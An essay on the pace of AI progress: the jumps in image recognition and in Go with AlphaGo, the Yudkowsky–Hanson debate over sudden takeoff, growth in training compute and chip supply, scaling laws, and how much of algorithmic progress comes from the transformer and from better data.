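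Progress seems to have been faster afterwards. The better of two people who tried the ImageNet task made 5.1% errors, and programs had beaten that by early 2016. Their error rate had fallen by more than 11 percentage points in under four years, or about 3 points a year. On the logarithmic scale, it fell more than three times as fast as before, although the earlier rate is based on a single interval.

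### AlphaGo and the computers behind it

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, each making up for roughly one amateur rank (kyu or dan). Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but less evenly than chess programs. In one contest against strong teenagers, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and at another point it did not change for three years. The contest's rules caused part of this unevenness, because programs could improve their record only in steps of two stones.

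By 2015, the leading Go programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, played like strong amateurs. That October, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games, which the president of the British Go Association called "a large, sudden jump in strength". In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, as Science News' *Year in review* (2016) reported.

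Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought this overstated the advance. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), he argued that one should first adjust for hardware, data and effort. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, it rated about 2,200, only slightly above Zen and Crazy Stone, and perhaps not above the newest version of Zen. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and rated well over 3,000. This 800-point lead, which means an expected score of 99%, came entirely from running the same program on more hardware. The number of GPUs had doubled about eight times, so each doubling was worth roughly 100 points, similar to what Grace reports for older Go programs.

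More effort also went into AlphaGo. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs, whereas AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, including people who knew computer Go well, and a large collection of human games to train on. Other Go programs were improving too. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016 after its makers added neural networks, and Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months.

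AlphaGo's lead over the trend depends on which years are used to measure the trend. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from past progress and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage considered only one year off. Progress then slowed, and against that slower trend AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early. Expert intuition was no more accurate than the extrapolation. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected to wait another decade, while Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take at most five years.

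Brundage's adjustments explain the jump in strength but do not remove it. Forecasting when a program would beat the champion required predicting that a rich company would take up Go, which no one could have inferred from the trend in Go ratings. Hardware was only part of the cause, since Brundage points out that AlphaGo's neural networks outplayed every earlier program even without searching through future moves, which those programs relied on.

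AlphaGo also fits Christiano's expectation that jumps will occur when a large laboratory takes over a problem from a few enthusiasts, although he wrote this after AlphaGo. In chess, computing power and effort mostly grew gradually, and so did ratings. In image recognition and Go, performance jumped when researchers suddenly applied much more computing power to neural networks.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2016 it was still unclear whether AlphaGo could have learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with random moves and learned entirely by playing itself. The original AlphaGo had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero combined the two, which made training by self-play much simpler (World Economic Forum, 2017).

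AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017 (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). That corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's specialised AI chips, far less hardware than the distributed version of AlphaGo had needed, so more hardware during play cannot explain the gain. Generating its training games took many more chips.

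### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sudden gains

These results revived an argument between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. About a decade earlier, they had debated whether a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because a capable system would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which different companies would build and share. Yudkowsky put more weight on the system's basic design.

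Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of that debate. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. One laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a fairly simple system. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program rewriting itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he had lost money betting against such rapid gains. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but thought that if progress had to be slow and piecemeal, even narrow AI should not have advanced this way.

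Hanson had already argued after the first AlphaGo matches that progress can be lumpier in a single product than in a whole economy. He calls progress "lumpy" if a few large advances provide most of the gains. He reasoned that one good idea may transform a product, but an economy grows more smoothly because it combines a great many products. He wrote that a Go program is like a product, while an AI able to do most human jobs would be more like an economy. He asked for a data set of software innovations to test whether AI really was different. One reader offered a small example from the board game Arimaa, where the winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes had contributed 80 points each, a few had contributed between 25 and 35 each, and many others had added only a little.

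When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, and expected general AI to need complex combinations of such tools. Some readers thought he was dismissing real evidence. One argued that similar neural networks had also transformed image recognition and Atari game playing, so AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth case than a first.

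That objection matters because Hanson thinks one big advance in AI is only weak evidence. He wrote in 2018 that it should not much change anyone's estimate of how often advances of each size occur, just as one huge earthquake should not much change the estimate for earthquakes. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

One advance as large as AlphaGo is weak evidence that a field is unusually lumpy, and two are stronger evidence. Suppose that each year such an advance has a 5% chance of happening in an ordinary field and a 20% chance in an unusually lumpy one. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 40% in the ordinary field and 89% in the lumpy one, a ratio of about 2 to 1 in favour of the lumpy field. The chance of at least two is 9% in the ordinary field and 62% in the lumpy one, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

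On this reasoning, it matters a lot whether AlexNet and AlphaGo count as one advance or two. Both relied on large neural networks running on GPUs, so they were not independent and could both be results of one large advance. That would fit poorly with Hanson's picture of many separate tools, since a single approach improved performance on different tasks. But Hanson is right that Go by itself is weak evidence about progress across the whole economy. Unlike most jobs, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times.

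### The citation test

Hanson also proposed a way to measure lumpiness directly. If a few huge advances dominate machine learning, he argued, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. He quoted a paper in *Science* that compared fields by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year:

relative citations = citations of the paper ÷ average for its field and year

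Citations can be compared across fields by dividing each paper's count by the average for its field, so a paper with 100 citations where the average is 10 scores the same as one with 30 where the average is 3. On this measure, most fields follow nearly the same curve, with many little-cited papers and a few very popular ones. To test whether machine learning differs, one would plot its recent papers in the same way and check whether a larger share have very high scores. Hanson expected little difference.

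Hanson himself noticed a weakness in the test within days. Researchers may cite papers according to their rank within the field instead of the size of the advance. The best paper of the year would then collect about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the second best or a hundred times better, and every field would show the same curve. He thought this unlikely but suggested also looking at the value of patents.

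The model he quoted also assumes that papers with many citations attract more, so an unequal distribution partly reflects popularity. And citations don't measure some of what caused the early jumps. LeCun attributes much of AlexNet's success to fast code and computing power behind an old method, and a company's secret work receives no citations.

Even a perfect measure of how lumpy ideas are would not settle whether capability can jump. The wiki page *Lumpiness* points out that many small insights might do almost nothing until the last one arrives and the system suddenly works. It also questions whether AI would need to be lumpier than other fields for a sudden takeoff, since citations are very unequal in every field. A normal result on Hanson's test would therefore be weak evidence against bursts, while an abnormal one would be more informative because it would contradict a pattern that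 holds across most of science.

Hanson still held this view in September 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, but considered it in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. He repeated that the distribution of citations does not vary by field. That claim is about academic research in general, so it does not replace a separate test of recent machine learning.

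Yudkowsky later came to think that events had supported a stronger version of his view than the one he had argued for. He was surprised by how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. But this also made him more willing to believe that AI could reach roughly human abilities through scaling alone, without a sudden burst of self-improvement first, and perhaps stay near that level for a while.

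## Growth in computing power since 2010

Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 4.7 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, roughly a billion times as many. That is about fivefold growth per year over almost thirteen years. This growth is the best reason to expect AI to follow a rising trend, because researchers have a fairly good idea of how extra compute affects a model.

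Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 notable models released since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. For frontier language models alone, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling about every five months. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, so rising spending and better chips roughly account for the whole trend.

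Estimates for single models are much less reliable than the trend, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Two Epoch AI lists give different figures for GPT-4.5's training compute, 2.1 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A threefold error equals about eight months of growth, which hardly affects a thirteen-year trend but matters a lot when judging whether one model was ahead of it.

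### The supply of chips

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin.

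Growth in the total stock of chips changes more slowly than growth in sales, because the stock includes chips from earlier years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates 2.6-fold growth over a more recent year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. The supply of chips surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since, but it still doubles about every nine months.

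The compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year, while the supply of computing power has grown 2.5-fold. Training compute could grow faster than supply because AI companies took a larger share of the world's chips and made each run longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Neither the companies' share of chips nor the length of runs can keep growing indefinitely.

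### What extra compute does

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the correct token a high probability, the loss is low, and if it gave the token a low probability, the loss is high. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. The best known is the Chinchilla formula, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

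loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. No model can get below the 1.69 term, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

DeepMind's own Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. To use ten times the compute, one can increase both by a factor of about 3.2:

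| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29% of the loss that better prediction could still remove. The first increase lowers the total loss by only 4%, which raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct token from 14.4% to 15.5%.

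Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same training methods. Its estimate implies that ten times the training compute makes a model's time horizon about 2.8 times as long, even if the methods stay the same.

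Scaling laws make progress partly predictable because a company can fit the curve to small, cheap training runs and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. But the estimated loss doesn't show which tasks the model will be able to do. The estimate also assumes that there is enough good text to train on, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) mentions reports that companies were running short of it.

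Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and was among the first researchers to document scaling laws, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI's underlying abilities have risen smoothly, while public opinion swings between the view that AI has hit a wall and the view that a breakthrough changes everything. Scaling laws support only part of this argument, because they relate loss to compute rather than to time. If compute grows in steps, they predict that AI will improve in steps too.

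### Why compute reaches models in steps

Training compute has in fact grown in steps. These are the largest increases in the record since 2020, using Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Multiple of the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 |
| FLAN 137B | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 |
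| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 |

In the 23 months after GPT-4, the record for training compute rose only 2.4-fold, and then Grok 3 raised it sevenfold at once. This jump was a recovery from a stall rather than a burst, since Grok 3 used almost exactly as much compute as fivefold annual growth from Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have reached by that date.

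In early 2025, when some people took the pause as a sign that larger models were no longer worth training, Epoch AI attributed it partly to better methods, which give companies a reason to wait. If efficiency doubles every five months, at the high end of Epoch AI's estimates, postponing a run by five months improves the model as much as doubling the budget. Spending on training had also stalled after GPT-3.

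Financing and construction add to the delay. A cluster of chips lasts years but a training run lasts months, so a run that costs $300 million may need a cluster that costs $3 billion or more. OpenAI and Anthropic rented their chips from larger companies, which might want to see good results from one generation before paying for the next. Even xAI, which built unusually quickly, needed four months to get 100,000 H100s running. These obstacles affected all the leading companies at about the same time, so their pauses coincided instead of averaging out.

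Chips and data centres also improve in jumps. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. By November 2026 the largest had reached 1.5 million.

Large training runs are rare partly because a failed one wastes so much compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a big run. Companies therefore spend much of their compute on small experiments, and the total they use can grow steadily while their largest model stays the same size.

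### The generation after GPT-4

Epoch AI expected the pause to end in 2025. It predicted that the leading companies would train models on about 100,000 H100s, using around 3 × 10^26 operations, or 14 times as many as GPT-4. It expected a leap at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It estimated that ten times the compute was equivalent to 17 months of better methods, and that the remaining ten months of the year would bring another ten months of better methods. The total was 27 months of progress by December, more than in the whole period since GPT-4.

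Developers carried out large training runs, but most of the best models came from smaller ones. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, yet Redwood Research found that neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 3 seemed much better than models that had used far less. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

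OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. In the first and longer stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict text. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Until 2024, post-training typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matched one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training.

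Epoch AI also predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025 that turned out to be too high. Its median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 90%, but Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was 75%, but OpenAI reported about 40% for GPT-5.2 in December. Epoch AI was right that companies could still build much larger models, but wrong to expect that most of the year's gains would come from doing so. The trend in training compute predicted the size of the largest training run better than it predicted which models would be best.

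The compute savings from post-training could not last long. By one estimate, companies were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started with a hundredth of pre-training's compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then require much more compute in total. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier growth. The commentary *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that the first models both notably larger than GPT-4 and trained with the newest methods appeared in late 2025, and were probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

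### What could slow the growth

AI companies cannot keep increasing their share of the world's chips indefinitely. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock of AI compute grew, but OpenAI used only 10–15% of the total at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* describes a scenario in which the top two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, they would reach that share in three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock.

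Chip manufacturing capacity also limits growth in computing power. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that AI chips took up about 15% of advanced manufacturing capacity. That share can double fewer than three times before it reaches 100%, after which growth has to come from new factories or better chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC's customers wanted it to expand even more.

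AI draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state. A data centre that uses a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and sites with a large power connection and the necessary permits are scarce. The supply of computing power is therefore slow to respond to demand, but it is easier to forecast a year or two ahead because the sites that will open then are already under construction.

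Cost is a more distant limit on this growth than one might expect. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and in June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that such spending would soon exceed the cash their businesses generated. Lenders were still willing to cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Google and the chip company Broadcom had promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. But once the leading companies can no longer increase their share, sustaining fourfold growth would require the world's spending on AI computing to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible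 only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Companies also need chips to run the models they have already trained. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024. OpenAI's data centres used about three times as much power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, but its projected spending on research compute rose only from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for running models seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Newer chips ease this pressure, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

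### What a slowdown would do to capability

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how much these limits might matter. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. They assume that companies split research compute in fixed proportions between experiments and final training runs. All growth rates below are logarithmic, so going from quadrupling to doubling every year halves the rate.

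The comparison of Llama and Qwen models gives the effect of effective compute on the horizon:

growth in horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

The model then ties algorithmic efficiency to compute as well. In the long run, efficiency grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which experimental compute grows, and the paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for that fraction. Since training and experimental compute grow together, this gives

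growth in horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth in compute ≈ 0.89 × growth in compute

If compute quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes about fourteen months to double. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have, the horizon takes about ten months to double.

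Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from OpenAI's history, then applied it to the company's spending projections. These projections imply that compute will keep growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, the slowdown delays the arrival of a model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task from 2029 to 2033, and of one with an 80% chance by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because easier ones mostly arrive before the slowdown begins.

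The evidence for a constant effect of compute is suggestive but limited. A single slope fits the Llama and Qwen data well, with an R² of 0.906, or 0.949 after a correction based on the Chinchilla formula. But the data include only 30 points from two model families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this levelling off, the estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

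The model's most important assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes by design the possibility that AI systems might do enough of the research to speed up progress even with the same number of chips. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, partly offset by more investment in algorithms. It also predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial amount of research once horizons reached tens of hours.

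The timing is also uncertain. In the model, capability responds almost immediately to a slowdown in compute growth, although Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that real companies need time to turn new compute into models. Redwood Research also expected compute growth to slow around 2029, but guessed that AI progress would not slow until two or three years later.

Becker later wrote in *Straight lines on graphs* that the model might underestimate progress, and that AI would probably reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown mattered. Recent measurements support him. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, models would have reached 16 hours in the spring of 2027, but the strongest models were already in that range by May 2026. The model's starting rate now looks too low, and a higher one puts more milestones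 before 2028, though the measurements do not refute the link between compute and capability.

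## The transformer and the size of algorithmic advances

Algorithmic progress, the other source of growth in effective compute, is harder to measure than computing power. It could come from many small improvements or from a few large discoveries. The obvious candidate for a large discovery is the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind nearly all of today's language models.

### Measuring an algorithm in units of compute

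The size of an algorithmic advance is its compute-equivalent gain, measured at the same loss:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer with the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can relate each token directly to all the earlier ones. For small models, the paper's fitted scaling laws are

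LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

where C is training compute. To come within 3.0 of the floor, the LSTM needs about 5.5 × 10^16 operations and the transformer about 4.8 × 10^15. The gain from switching is therefore about 11.

The same idea gives a rate of progress for a whole field if one tracks the compute needed for a fixed result from year to year. The rates vary a lot. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition but every 4 months in Go, though the Go figure is rougher and covers a shorter period.

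### A steady trend, partly by assumption

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in language models from 231 models, scored on how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text. They modified the Chinchilla formula to multiply a model's parameters and training tokens by fixed factors for each year that passes, which treats later models as if they had more of both than they do. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023, while the compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold.

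"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is 2.85 halvings, or about two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate. Training compute was also quadrupling every year, so the same gain equals only about ten months of growth in effective compute.

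This method cannot show whether the rest of the progress was smooth, because its equations assume that it was. Ho and colleagues tested for a single change of speed, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as the turning point. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year of the transformer, but they found little difference with the other dates. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, and their test could easily have missed a modest one. They also warned that no models in their data directly showed a gain close to 22,000.

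### Looking for the individual discoveries

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, tries to identify the separate improvements behind that number. The researchers first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They swapped individual components of a small modern transformer for older versions and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

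Most components improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. The product of the separate gains would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but it measured only 7.9 times as efficient because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and one more design change brought the total to about 76, which was still nearly 300 times too small.

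The missing gains appeared when they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of about 8 at a loss of 3.4 above the floor to 29 at a loss of 2.5. A transformer with its main components returned to older versions improved with compute almost as quickly as the modern one, so the later refinements had somewhat reduced the compute needed to train transformers of every size, with little effect on how fast they improved.

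A second discovery also became more valuable with scale. In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. The Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but different results for large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. There they estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for 72% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. They concluded that algorithmic progress had been more punctuated than the smooth trend suggested, with rare changes of design separated by long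 periods of refinement.

The "everything else" may also depend on scale. Its largest part is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of a model's parameters process each token. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that put the gain at 7 for 10^22 operations and another that put it at 20 for 10^20. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

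### How one discovery can look like a steady trend

An invented example shows how a single discovery can produce years of apparent progress. Suppose the loss above the floor is 10 ÷ C^(1/4) with an old method and 10 ÷ C^(1/3) with a new one, where C is compute. Researchers discover the new method when C is 1, where the two methods are equally good. Compute then quadruples every year.

| Year | Compute | Loss above floor, old method | Loss above floor, new method | Compute the old method would need to match the new | Gain |
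|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.07 | 6.30 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.00 | 3.97 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.54 | 2.50 | 256 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.50 | 1.57 | 1,625 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.77 | 0.99 | 10,321 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 65,536 | 16.0 |

In this example, the gain over the old method grows by 59% a year even though nobody discovers anything after year 0. An analyst who compared each year's best model with the old method would report steady algorithmic progress. Using the real curves and the historical growth in compute, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew by about 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models showed no growth in efficiency.

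The timing of a discovery also affects whether it looks like a burst. In year 0, the new method brings no immediate benefit and only speeds up later progress, so it is a pure slope change. If researchers had found it in year 6, they would have gained a factor of 16 at once. The real transformer seems to have brought both a jump and a slope change. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 budgets it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, equal to over four years of progress on Ho and colleagues' trend, and its lead kept growing as budgets rose.

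This may explain much of the difference between 77 and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2. In their equations, the transformer has almost the same advantage at every scale, 6.6 at 10^22 operations and 7.2 at 10^25. If its lead actually grew as models got larger, that growth would have shown up in their equations as an effect of the passage of time.

Gains of this kind slow when compute growth slows. If compute doubled every year in the example instead of quadrupling, the gain would grow by only 26% a year. Forethought makes the same point with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which gave higher totals than the current one. By those figures, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have become only 155 times as efficient if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations.

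The size of these gains is much less certain than their pattern. The largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of about 100,000. If the difference between the two slopes is made up to 25% larger or smaller, the total gain ranges from 485 to about 36,000, compared with the original estimate of 3,360. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the slopes, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

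### How much is due to data

Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Including their error margins, the estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and 50-fold.

The estimates vary so much partly because good data are scarce. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that efficiency improves 244 million-fold a year. Ho and colleagues use a more careful statistical method, but it assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

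Epoch AI also doubted that new algorithms alone could explain such fast progress. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs are not that different. Better data could account for part of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to text written by other models. One small model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's performance after learning from its outputs, with only 3% of its training compute. (That figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model.)

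Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested this directly. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on the different combinations. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold. Both changes together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about fifteenfold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold improvement, so these improvements overlapped too.

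These results are consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. They suggest that data improved more than model design in the years after the transformer arrived. But careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text. Patel and Han also point out that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models cannot measure.

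Progress in data looks more gradual than progress in design, though it may not last. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post about an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, predicts that progress will slow once developers run out of new data, around 2028 to 2031. Epoch AI noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement, whereas scale-dependent algorithms cannot, because their gains grow only when compute does.

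### Algorithms outside machine learning

Large, rare improvements are normal in other parts of computer science. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family contains the algorithms that give exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. About half of them barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Hardware speed rose smoothly over the same period, but algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements".

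One example is the problem of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of a million numbers, the first method, from 1977, needed roughly 10^18 steps. Within two years, two better methods cut this to 10^12 and then to about 20 million, and a fourth cut it to a million in 1982. No later method has lowered this rough count.

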